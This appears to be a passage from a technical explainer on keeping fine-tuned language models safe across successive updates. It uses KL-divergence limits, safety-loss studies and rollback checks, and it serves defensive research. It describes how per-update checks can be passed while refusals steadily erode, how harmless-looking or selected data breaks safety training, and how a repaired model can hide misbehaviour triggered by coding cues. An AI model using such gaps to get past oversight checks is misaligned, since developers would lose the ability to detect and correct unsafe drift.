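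For the model whose compliance rises from 1% to 50%, K1 is 3.91 for a compliant response and −0.68 for a refusal, while K3 is 2.93 and 0.30. Both average 1.61 nats, the correct divergence, so both are unbiased estimates of its value. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, which is why many developers prefer it.

But an unbiased estimate can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the newer model refuses once in a million responses and the true divergence is 4.61 nats. K1 gives 4.61 for every compliant response, while K3 gives 3.62. K3 is correct on average only because it gives about 990,000 for the rare refusal. A developer who uses K3 on 1,000 sampled responses will almost certainly see no refusal and report 3.62 nats.

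K1 is unreliable when the new behaviour is rare. Suppose the probability of a harmful response rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, a divergence of 0.0059 nats. A sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no harmful one, in which case K1 gives −0.001. If one does appear, K1 gives 0.013, more than twice the true value. K3 would do no better. Comparing the full set of next-token probabilities at each position helps if the harmful response differs from other responses at the first token, because the change in probability shows up even when the model samples another token. It doesn't help if the change comes only after an opening that is missing from the sample.

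A formula that measures the divergence correctly can also be wrong for training. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, or put it in the training loss and differentiate it. Shah and colleagues compared the gradients from both methods with the true gradient of the divergence when a model trains on its own fresh responses.

| Formula | Where it goes | Average gradient | Training |
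|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | correct | stable |
| K1 | loss | zero | sometimes unstable |
| K3 | reward | biased | collapsed |
| K3 | loss | biased | stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise. GRPO normally uses K3 in the loss, which at each token gives the gradient of the KL with the older model first. A GRPO run with a KL penalty therefore doesn't optimise the stated objective, so the cap of Δr/β on its divergence doesn't strictly apply. Putting either formula in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient. When training reuses responses from an earlier version of the model, all four arrangements in the table are biased.

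The choice affected results on tasks outside the training data. After training only on mathematics with β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.7% on college biology with K1 in the reward and 52.5% with K3 in the loss.

### When the prompts change between updates

When a model is fine-tuned on medicine, then law, then code, each update can be measured on its own subject, as *RL's Razor* did for single rounds. A limit on each update's divergence then leaves most behaviour unchecked. For example, the legal update could change how the model answers dangerous requests without affecting the divergence on legal questions. The same limit can also be strict for one subject and loose for another. In the comparison by Kini and colleagues, the reinforcement learning model would have met a limit of 20 nats on news questions but exceeded it on toxicity prompts.

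When each update is measured on different prompts, a path sum can be smaller than the total change, even with total variation distance, for which the sum is normally an upper bound. Suppose a medical update moves the model by 0.1 on medical prompts and 0.3 on legal ones, and a legal update moves it by 0.1 on legal prompts and 0.3 on medical ones. If each update's owner measures only their own subject, the path sum is 0.2, but the real change on either subject could be as large as 0.4.

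Small changes in rare responses make both counts less reliable, even if the prompts stay the same. Suppose each of 100 updates raises the probability of a harmful response by one in 10,000, starting from one in a million. Early on, a sample of 500 responses will usually contain no harmful ones. Later samples will contain some, but the previous model was almost as likely to give them, so they add very little to the estimated divergence between the two models. By the end, the model gives harmful responses 1% of the time. If 500 of its responses are used to compare it directly with the original, there is a 99% chance that at least one will be harmful, and each harmful response has a log ratio of 9.2.

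The direct divergence also changes with the prompts, so a fall from one year to the next may only mean that the developer switched to easier ones. The developer can correct this later by running the new prompts through the original and the current model, whereas correcting a path sum would also require every model in between.

The repaired model in the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is harder to assess by direct comparison, because it could look close to the original on standard questions. To find the remaining misalignment this way, a developer would have to include prompts with coding cues. A per-update check or a path sum that included the standard questions would have recorded a large change after the insecure-code update, before the repair hid it.

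## Whether safety losses build up over successive fine-tunings

A limit on total change is worth having only if small safety losses add up over successive fine-tunings. They might instead cancel out, or the first fine-tuning might cause nearly all the loss. Most experiments cover a single round of training, but in one, the same model went through five rounds.

### Five subjects in a row

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo and colleagues added finance and general science to their chain of medicine, law and code. They trained with LoRA, a common method that freezes the model's weights and trains small add-on matrices. The table gives the safety score after each round for ordinary training, SafeAnchor and two rival defences. One rival, SafeGrad, removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with safety training. The other mixes 10% safety examples into the training data.

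| After training on | Ordinary | SafeGrad | 10% safety examples | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *(original model)* | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 76.2 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 67.4 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 60.5 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 54.3 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

Every round of fine-tuning lowered the score, whatever the method. With ordinary training, the successive losses were 13.1, 16.8, 17.9, 10.9 and 7.8 points. Guo and colleagues describe the first three as compounding. They attribute the later slowdown to a floor, because even a badly damaged Llama-2 chat model refuses about 20% of harmful prompts.

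It is hard to establish that the losses compound, because each round used a different subject. In the paper's measurements, code interfered most with the weights that matter for safety, so the third round may have done the most damage because it was code, regardless of what came before it. Ordinary training on the first three subjects ended with a score between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six possible orders, but the paper reports only the final scores. Settling the question would require knowing how much safety a model loses from the code training when it has had no other fine-tuning.

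The pattern also depends on the scale used. A fall from 91 to 78 more than doubles the distance from a perfect score, while a fall from 62 to 44 increases it by less than half. In log odds, the five losses are 1.08, 0.81, 0.73, 0.46 and 0.38, so each round did less damage than the one before. In plain points, the total loss of 66.5 is almost exactly five times the loss from the first round. The best simple description of this chain is probably that the losses roughly add up until there is little left to lose.

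### How SafeAnchor slows the loss

SafeAnchor has four parts:

1. It finds the directions in the weights that matter most for safety, by computing the Fisher matrix F on 500 safety examples. In each layer, about eight directions account for 90% of the total. It repeats this after every round and merges the new directions with the old.
2. During training, it removes the component of each gradient that lies along those directions. The removal is less strict in layers where safety depends less on the weights.
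3. It adds a KL penalty on the safety examples, with the model from just before the current round as the reference.
4. After each round, it measures refusals on 200 harmful prompts. If the rate is more than 5% below the original model's, it trains for another 200 steps on a mixture that includes the safety examples.

Guo and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured the result after three subjects.

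| Version | Safety score | Subject score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Strict removal of gradient components | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed removal | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Relaxed removal and KL penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Full method, with monitoring and repair | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Full method, safety directions never updated | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Changing the gradients accounts for 38.8 of the 41.6 points gained. The KL penalty contributes only 1.3, though it was added when there was little left to recover, and nobody tested it alone or with the original model as its reference.

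The penalty compares each model with the one before it, while the monitor compares each model's refusals with the original's. In the SafeAnchor column of the first table, each round kept about 97% or more of the previous model's score. A rule that allowed a 5% loss per round would therefore have passed all five rounds, even though the total loss from the original exceeded 5% after the third round and reached 10.7% after the fifth.

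The monitor did not fully prevent this. After the code round, the average score was already more than 5% below the original's, but the monitor triggered a repair in only two of five runs. The monitor measures only refusals, while the score also includes truthfulness and bias, which may explain the difference.

Guo and colleagues measured how far the safety directions turned, though they do not report any KL values. On their scale, 0 means the same directions and about 1 means unrelated ones. The directions turned by 0.24, 0.27 and 0.29 in the first three rounds, and by 0.38 from start to finish. The total would have been about 0.80 if the turns had all gone the same way and about 0.46 if they had been at right angles, so they seem to have partly cancelled. However, SafeAnchor merges old directions into each new set, which by itself would hold them in place.

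### A theory of accelerating loss

SafeAnchor relies on the idea that training can leave safety intact by avoiding a few sensitive directions. A random update to a model with billions of weights would barely change those directions, so it should have little effect on safety. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested this by comparing harmless instruction training with two random changes to the weights, each as large as the real update in every part of the model. The training raised the rate of unsafe answers in Korean, as measured by a safety classifier, by 14.1 percentage points, while the random changes shifted it by +0.3 and −0.3 points. The direction of real updates therefore matters, and for some reason they affect the sensitive directions.

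Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation in which training starts out harmless and then curves towards danger. They define safety loss as the fall in the average log probability of ideal responses to safety prompts. Their theory makes these assumptions:

- The original model gives exactly the ideal distribution of responses. The safety loss then equals KL(original ‖ newer) on the safety prompts, which for small changes is about ½ΔᵀFΔ.
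- F is large in a few directions and close to zero in the rest.
- The first gradient of the new task, g, has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
- As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. A number γ measures how strongly.

They also treat training as a smooth path downhill instead of a series of separate steps. After training for a time t, the change in the weights is

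−t · g + ½t² · Hg + terms in t³ and higher,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The first term misses the sensitive directions, but the second does not. Its length in those directions, weighted by F, is at least ½γt². The safety loss is half the square of this length, or

γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the loss by 16. If the first gradient had pointed partly into the sensitive directions, the length would have grown in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t², so doubling the time would have multiplied the loss by only four. On this theory, a short test run could look safe and a slightly longer one could do serious damage.

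The law applies only to the early part of a run, and Springer and colleagues do not say how long that part lasts. It also does not apply at the very start, before the t² drift has outgrown any small overlap g had with the sensitive directions.

The proof also has a gap. It replaces the KL divergence with its quadratic approximation and allows for an error that grows as t³. For small t, where the law is supposed to hold, this error is larger than t⁴ (ten times as large at t = 0.1), so the lower bound can be negative. The gap may be repairable. If the first gradient has no first-order effect on the probability of any response to a safety prompt, the log ratios start at order t², and KL is about half their average square, which is of order t⁴. But other effects of order t² could add to the drift or cancel part of it, so the size of the loss would remain uncertain.

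The theorem gives limited information about a chain of fine-tunings, because it describes one run with one objective, and a new task brings a new gradient and new curvature. The quadratic form is more informative. If each round moves the model equally far along the same sensitive direction, the cross term makes the safety loss in the second round three times that in the first, and the loss in the third round five times that in the first. In the SafeAnchor chain, the losses in the second and third rounds were 1.3 and 1.4 times that in the first, although these were measured in points on a bounded score, not log probabilities.

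Experiments by Springer and colleagues support the first half of the theory. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets and found that F was concentrated in a few directions. They also estimated ΔᵀFΔ for each finished model. When they trained all the weights, the models trained on bad medical advice and risky financial advice had high values and were also more harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama's harmfulness rose from 1.11 to 3.65 and 3.82 on these two datasets, compared with 1.38 for school mathematics and 1.77 for dialogue summaries. One set of harmless-looking examples, chosen in advance for the damage they do, raised harmfulness to 3.70 without a clearly higher value of ΔᵀFΔ. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship between ΔᵀFΔ and harmfulness.

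None of these experiments tests the fourth-power law, because they do not track safety during training or estimate γ, which would take too much computation.

Springer and colleagues conclude that defences like gradient removal protect a model only temporarily unless they keep tracking the sensitive directions. The SafeAnchor ablation partly supports this, since leaving the directions fixed lowered the score by 5.1 points over three rounds. But the fixed version still scored 80.1, compared with 43.6 for ordinary training, so its protection lasted fairly well through three subjects.

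### Safety within a single run

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked safety over the course of training. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on harmful examples and called the resulting change in weights a "danger direction". They derived a "safety direction" the same way, from safety training. Then they fine-tuned the original on harmless instructions and measured how far its weights had moved in each direction from the starting point.

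The weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. For Qwen3-8B, trained on 5,000 examples, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights moved 6 units towards danger. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. Llama-2-7B-Chat's score also fell slowly at first and then quickly. Llama-3.1-8B's score followed the same pattern on one dataset but fell more evenly on the other.

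Safety loss appears to accelerate when plotted against distance moved in the weights, but to level off when plotted against the number of training examples. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples moved its weights about 8 units and lowered its safety score from about 5 to 3.8. Fine-tuning it on 50,000 examples moved them about 12 units and lowered the score from about 5 to −0.3. The loss was more than four times as large for 1.5 times the distance, whereas a quadratic law would predict a loss 2.25 times as large. But the larger run used nearly 17 times as much data, so the loss per example was smaller.

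*Lost in Refusal* suggests that safety loss grows more nearly in proportion to distance than with its square. Applying a quarter of the harmless update raised the unsafe rate by 4.0 points on average over three runs (95% range 1.5 to 6.6), and the full update raised it by 14.1 points in one of those runs. If the loss grew with the square of the distance, a quarter of the update would have produced a sixteenth of the full effect, or about 0.9 points, which is below that range. The comparison is rough because the full-update figure comes from a single run. A quarter of the update also caused no detectable loss of task performance, so a developer watching the task score would have had no warning.

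### When a hundred examples are enough

Accumulation matters less if the first small fine-tuning already causes most of the safety loss. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 100 or 5,000 harmless instructions. They also tested versions that they had first trained further for safety on 10,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

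| Starting model | Before | All weights, 100 | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, extra safety training | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, extra safety training | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Training all the weights on 100 examples (25 gradient steps) did about as much damage as training them on 5,000. With LoRA, the damage was small at first and kept growing. This may be why safety in the SafeAnchor chain, which also used LoRA, declined over several rounds instead of collapsing in the first.

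The collapse after 100 examples also depends on aggressive training. Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Few developers would release such a model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B at a tenth of the learning rate used for Llama. After training on the 1,000 examples they ranked as most dangerous, the model gave unsafe answers to only 10.7% of harmful requests.

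A common explanation for the damage is gradient conflict, in which some harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones would. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested this by picking the 100 examples with the least conflict. In a Llama model with a little extra safety training, 54.2% of answers were then unsafe, compared with 83.0% with random examples. Selecting examples with a second measure of conflict gave smaller reductions for two of the three Llama versions and increased unsafe answers in the third, from 63.4% to 70.6%. Avoiding conflict therefore helps somewhat, but general drift is enough to break refusals.

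The choice of examples mattered far more in the LoRA experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. They scored each example by how much further it pushed the weights towards danger than towards safety. After fine-tuning on 1,000 high-scoring examples from one dataset, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers 71.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% after fine-tuning on 1,000 low-scoring ones. So with gentler training, two rounds of the same length on equally innocent-looking data can have very different effects. This makes the number of rounds or examples a poor measure of risk. Deliberately harmful data has an even stronger effect. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, had already found that ten harmful examples could disrupt the safety training of major chat models.

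The damage from harmless data is easy to undo. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning, and fifty were enough after the 5,000-example fine-tuning. In the Llama model with the most safety training, making the model begin with a refusal phrase reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. Guo, Chen and colleagues also copied the final-layer activations from the safe model into the damaged one as it produced its first token, which restored 97% of its lost preference for refusing. They conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning has disrupted the last step, which turns recognition into refusal.

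If so, a chain can lose safety and regain it several times, and the latest model's safety may depend little on how far the chain has moved. But a score of 0% does not prove that a repair is complete. The experiments with insecure code showed that a repaired model can pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the earlier training data.

### Fine-tunings that pull in different directions

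Safety fell in every round of the SafeAnchor chain, which may be unusual. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) tested 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes and others they trained under controlled conditions. The changes in safety were often large, and many models improved on some safety tests but got worse on others.

Other comparisons are similarly mixed. According to *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), among medical fine-tunes, UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. *SafeTune* (2026) found that refusal rates fell by up to 64.5 percentage points after one pass through harmless data, but training on code hardly affected some models. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*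 used the same harmless data in nine languages and found that compliance with adversarial prompts rose as much as fourfold for some combinations of training and test language.

If the rounds in a chain were independent and equally likely to help or harm, their effects would largely cancel. Sixteen rounds that each changed safety by 5 points would typically produce a total change of about 20 points, compared with 80 if every change were in the same direction. A public model fine-tuned by many unrelated owners in turn might behave a little like this. A company that fine-tunes for the same kind of helpfulness every time probably should not expect the effects to cancel.

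Noise makes a slow decline in safety hard to see from one round to the next. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, compared 150 fine-tuned models and found that harmfulness scores differed even between runs that used the same data and settings but different random seeds. Sampling error adds to this variation. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, a test with 200 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 3. A steady loss of 1 point per round would therefore be too small to detect by comparing one model with the next, but after twenty rounds the total loss of 20 points would be obvious in a comparison with the original.

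### Defences from continual learning

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on new tasks without losing old ones. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated safety as the old task. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training, then fine-tuned it once on school mathematics, film reviews or code, using several established defences:

- EWC penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its importance for safety, as estimated from F.
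- LwF penalises changes in the model's internal activations on the new task's prompts, compared with the safety-trained model.
- A-GEM adjusts any gradient that would make the model worse on stored safety examples.
- DER stores the safety-trained model's outputs on a few hundred safety examples and penalises any departure from them.

| Method | Unsafe answers after maths | Maths score | Unsafe answers after code | Code score |
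|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

Storing a few safety examples worked much better than protecting individual weights. When harmful examples replaced a tenth of the maths data, DER kept unsafe answers at 2.3% with 250 stored safety examples and at 3.5% with 50.

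LwF matched DER in that test, at 2.7%, but when the harmful share rose to a fifth, LwF let through 55.6% and DER 3.5%. This may be partly because LwF limits changes to the model's behavior on the user's own data, while DER does so on safety examples. However, DER also made the model refuse more harmless prompts that looked dangerous. With a tenth of the data harmful, it refused 14.4% of them, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary training.

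These results cover only one fine-tuning after the safety training. In the SafeAnchor chain, EWC ended at 52.1 after three subjects, only 8.5 points better than ordinary training, and mixing in 10% safety examples lost about 8 points per round. DER looks promising for a chain because a developer could store the original model's outputs on safety prompts once, then use them in every round to penalise distance from the original without running it again. Alssum and colleagues did not test DER over several rounds.

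### One chain, three counts

Over the first few rounds of LoRA training on different subjects, safety losses seem roughly to add, and they level off when few refusals are left. Training all the weights aggressively can reach that plateau in a single short round. The evidence that losses accelerate comes from individual runs plotted against distance in the weights, and nobody has shown that earlier rounds make a later round more harmful. These conclusions rest heavily on SafeAnchor, a study of models with 7 billion parameters, because no other study measured safety after every round of a chain.

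None of the studies described here compared training on the same data in one large round with training in many small ones. The comparisons of 100 with 5,000 examples, or 3,000 with 50,000, vary the amount of data instead of the number of rounds. Without a penalty, there is no obvious reason why splitting the data into rounds should matter much, except that it can change the order of the examples and restarts the learning rate and optimiser. With a KL penalty towards the latest model, it should matter a good deal, because each new round loosens the limit on the total distance from the original model.

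Nor did any of these studies record the per-update divergence, the path sum and the direct divergence alongside safety. There is therefore no direct evidence on which count best predicts the loss of safety in a chain. The scores from SafeAnchor can at least illustrate how far the counts might part. Suppose the score under ordinary training were simply the percentage of harmful requests refused. The smallest KL divergences that could produce those changes, in nats and with the newer model first, would be:

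| After training on | Score | Latest update | Path sum | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 78.3 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Law | 61.5 | 0.072 | 0.152 | 0.333 |
| Code | 43.6 | 0.065 | 0.217 | 0.738 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 0.025 | 0.242 | 1.05 |
| Science | 24.9 | 0.015 | 0.257 | 1.30 |

All five rounds could pass a limit of 0.1 nats per update. The divergence of each update shrinks along the chain, so a developer watching only that figure might think the model was stabilizing. All five could also pass a limit of 0.3 nats on the path sum. The same limit on the direct divergence would stop the chain after the law round, when the model still refused 61.5% of harmful requests.

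## Building a safety constraint for a series of fine-tunings

A safety constraint can combine a limit on each update, which makes training more reliable, with a comparison to the original model, which limits the total change. A developer can include the two measures in the training objective, in the checks on each finished model, or in both.

### Penalising distance from two models

With two reference models, the objective for the round that follows model πₖ is

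average reward − β₀ · KL(π ‖ π₀) − β₁ · KL(π ‖ πₖ).

The coefficient β₀ sets the pull towards the original model and β₁ the pull towards the latest one. Written out, the objective is the average, over π's own responses, of

r + β₀ · log π₀ + β₁ · log πₖ − (β₀ + β₁) · log π.

This has the same form as the objective with one reference, so the optimum is again an exponential tilt:

πₖ₊₁ ∝ π₀^(β₀/(β₀+β₁)) · πₖ^(β₁/(β₀+β₁)) · exp(r/(β₀+β₁)).

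Let uₖ be log(πₖ/π₀), leaving out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This log tilt records how much more or less likely each response has become since the original. Dividing the formula above by π₀ and taking logarithms gives

uₖ₊₁ = (β₁ · uₖ + r)/(β₀ + β₁).

The tilt starts at zero. If the reward stays the same, then after k rounds it is

uₖ = (r/β₀) · (1 − ρᵏ), where ρ = β₁/(β₀ + β₁).

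Since ρ is less than one, the tilt settles at r/β₀. A single round with coefficient β₀ and only the original as reference has the same optimum. The β₁ penalty therefore makes the model move in smaller steps but doesn't change where training ends up.

The table applies this to the earlier example, a response with a reward of 1 that the original model gives one time in a thousand.

| Penalties | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Eventually | Largest single round | Eventual direct divergence |
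|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model only, β₁ = 1 | 0.27% | 95.7% | 100% | 0.122 nats | 6.9 nats |
| Original only, β₀ = 0.25 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 0.155 nats | 0.155 nats |
| Both, β₀ = 0.25 and β₁ = 0.75 | 0.27% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 0.0013 nats | 0.155 nats |

Real training rarely reaches the optimum, but a useful bound survives. In any round, the developer could leave the model as it is, which incurs no β₁ penalty. If every round scores at least as well as that, adding up the rounds gives

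β₀ · KL(πₙ ‖ π₀) + β₁ · (path sum) ≤ total gain in average reward.

The direct divergence is therefore at most the gain divided by β₀, as with a fixed reference, and the path sum is at most the gain divided by β₁.

In most chains the reward changes from one round to the next, and the tilt is then a weighted average of r/β₀ over the rounds so far, with more weight on recent ones. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the exact optimum can make a response at most exp(1/β₀) times as likely as it was originally, however many rounds there are. In the earlier example, the company's reward functions all scored compliance 0.1 higher than refusal, and ten rounds with resets and β = 0.1 multiplied the odds of compliance by about 22,000. If the company instead splits the penalty equally, with β₀ and β₁ both 0.05, the odds can rise by a factor of at most exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4.

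The constraint also weakens the effects of earlier fine-tuning. Each new round multiplies the tilt from earlier rounds by ρ, which is one half when the two coefficients are equal. On prompts that all the tasks share, only an eighth of the medical tilt would then remain after three later rounds. With β₀ = 0.01 and β₁ = 0.09, 73% would remain, but the limit on the odds of compliance would go back up to 22,000. A developer can partly avoid this trade-off by applying the β₀ penalty only to safety prompts, where no task needs the model to change.

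### Methods that use two references

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) uses almost exactly this objective. Its algorithm, MTPO, trains a model on whole conversations. The reward is the probability that a judge prefers the model's conversation to one by the current version of the same model, so the reward changes as the model improves.

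The idea predates MTPO, which builds on Nash-MD, a 2023 method with a single penalty towards a blend of the latest model and the original. The blend averages the two models' log probabilities, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For a given blend, this penalty differs from two separate penalties, one towards each model, only by a constant, so the optimum is the same.

In MTPO, β₀ stays fixed while β₁ starts at zero and grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the steps get smaller. Lang and colleagues prove that the model converges to a Nash equilibrium, here a model that no other would beat, counting both the judge's preferences and the penalties for leaving the original. Their bound on the remaining KL divergence is inversely proportional to the number of rounds.

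Lang and colleagues did not test the two-reference form. They dropped the penalty towards the latest model to keep training simple and efficient, though they expected that including it would improve performance and stability. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, their best 3-billion-parameter model won 86% of comparisons against one trained with a conventional reward model. Neither model had a penalty towards the latest version, so this result is evidence for learning directly from preferences, not for adding a second reference.

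*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* uses two references in its experiments fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image model. The method trains the log ratio between the new model and a moving reference to match the reward. The moving reference is a running average of recent weights, so it lags behind the latest model. A separate KL penalty keeps the model close to the fixed, guided version of the original. This penalty is weaker for images with low rewards, to leave room for correction, and stronger for images with high rewards, where the model is more likely to be exploiting a flaw in the reward.

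In one task, the reward was the accuracy of text in the picture. The table also gives the score from ImageReward, a model of human preferences, on unrelated prompts.

| Model | Text accuracy | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| Centered Reward Distillation | 0.92 | 0.87 |

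The paper takes its moving reference from DiffusionNFT, which drew the most accurate text but whose pictures became much less appealing. The two-reference method was five points less accurate than DiffusionNFT but kept the original model's ImageReward score. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty did about as well as the two-reference method, and the main advantage the paper claims over it is faster training.

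How quickly the moving reference followed the model also mattered. When it followed quickly, the model learned faster, but its divergence from the original became large and erratic. The model ended up drawing plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the reward but ruined the pictures.

The comparisons provide modest support for using two references. They did not remove one reference at a time while holding everything else constant, and they measured picture quality rather than safety. For now, the mathematical case for two references is stronger than the experimental one.

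### Four checks on each update

A penalty only steers training. The finished model may still have moved too far, because the run stopped short of the optimum or because the penalty covered the wrong prompts. A developer who wants a real limit has to measure each finished model and be willing to reject it. One workable procedure has four parts:

1. **Step limit.** Measure KL(πₖ ‖ πₖ₋₁) on the new task's prompts, on ordinary prompts and on safety prompts. Investigate any update that is much larger than planned.
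2. **Direct limit.** Measure KL(πₖ ‖ π₀) on a fixed set of safety prompts, and cap it.
3. **Behavioural tests.** Run the safety tests that the original passed, with pass marks derived from the original's scores and set before the first update.
4. **Rollback.** If a model fails, keep the last version that passed in service, and start the next attempt from there.

The direct limit applies only to safety prompts because the developer wants the model to change on other prompts. An unusually large step on the other prompts is still a warning that something went wrong in that round.

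Measuring divergence is useful even on prompts that the tests already cover. A test needs a person or another model to judge which responses are unsafe, and these judges make mistakes. Divergence can be measured without that judgment, so it can reveal a kind of bad response that nobody thought to score. The tests are still necessary because divergence cannot distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. SafeAnchor's monitor is a simple version of the third check, since it compares each model's refusals with the original's.

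The developer can derive the direct limit from the pass mark. Suppose the original complies with 1% of the dangerous requests in the set and the developer will tolerate at most 5%. By the bound for a single event, the limit should be

0.05 · log(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 · log(0.95/0.99) = 0.041 nats.

Rounding down to 0.04 nats keeps average compliance on these prompts just below 5%. For much rarer harms, the limit would be impractically small, so the developer has to rely on targeted tests instead.

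### A chain of ten updates

Suppose a company fine-tunes this model ten times. Each round's reward slightly favours compliance, so each update multiplies the odds of complying with a dangerous request by 1.5. Each update also shifts the wording of all responses slightly, always in the same direction. The change in wording alone contributes 0.001 nats per update. Like aligned Gaussian moves, these changes add up to 0.001 · k² nats of direct divergence after k updates.

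The step limit is 0.02 nats, the direct limit is 0.04 nats, and the model must refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests. All divergences in the table are for the safety prompts.

| Update | Compliance | Latest update | Path sum | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 4.9% | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
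| 5 | 7.1% | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.106 |
| 7 | 14.7% | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 36.8% | 0.019 | 0.086 | 1.14 |

The direct limit is triggered first, at update 4. The model would probably fail the refusal test at update 5. The step limit is not triggered in these ten updates. It would first be triggered at update 11, when the model complies with 47% of dangerous requests. A behavioural test that compared each model with the previous one and allowed a 5-point loss would be triggered at update 8.

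These are the true values, but a developer can only estimate them. With 500 sampled responses, the standard error of the direct divergence at update 4 is about 0.018 nats, slightly more than the margin by which the model exceeds the limit. With 5,000 responses it is below 0.006, which is small enough. The refusal test is noisy too. With 500 responses, the fourth model has a 39% chance of failing it, although its true refusal rate is just above the pass mark.

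After the failure at update 4, the company keeps the third model in service and has to train the fourth differently. It could correct the reward, add safety examples, or bring the original back as a second reference. Suppose it chooses the last option and keeps the total penalty the same, with a third of it on the original and two thirds on the latest model. The log tilt then cannot exceed three times that of the first update, which is the level the third model has already reached. If each round reaches its optimum, further rounds with the same reward would leave compliance at 3.3% and the direct divergence at 0.026 nats on these prompts.

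The step limit is more useful when a failure is abrupt. If a badly designed reward raised compliance from 1% to 10% in the first round, the divergence would be at least 0.144 nats, and that round would trigger the step limit, the direct limit and the refusal test. If the damage appeared only on medical prompts, it might trigger only the step limit.

Some failures would get past every check. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, for example, misbehaviour appeared only when a prompt resembled the training data. The company should therefore add prompts that resemble each round's training data, and run the original model on them too so that the models can still be compared directly.

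Rollback restores only the model. If the company used a rejected model to generate training data, the data can carry the fault into later versions, so the company has to discard that data too.

### Replacing the original

The direct limit will also flag harmless changes, such as teaching the model to add a helpline number whenever it refuses a request about self-harm. If this happens often, the original model has become a poor standard and the company needs a different standard.

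Before switching to the new reference, the company should test it at least as thoroughly as it tested the original. The tests should include people trying to break the model, and prompts similar to those from every earlier round of training.

Each replacement also restores the full budget. The progression below is the worst case for a direct limit of 0.04 nats and an original model that complies 1% of the time.

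| Replacements so far | Highest compliance the direct limit allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 4 | 48% |

If the company replaces the reference once a year, the limit that protected the first model gives almost no protection by the fifth year. The fixed pass mark of 95% refusals prevents this because it stays the same when the reference changes.

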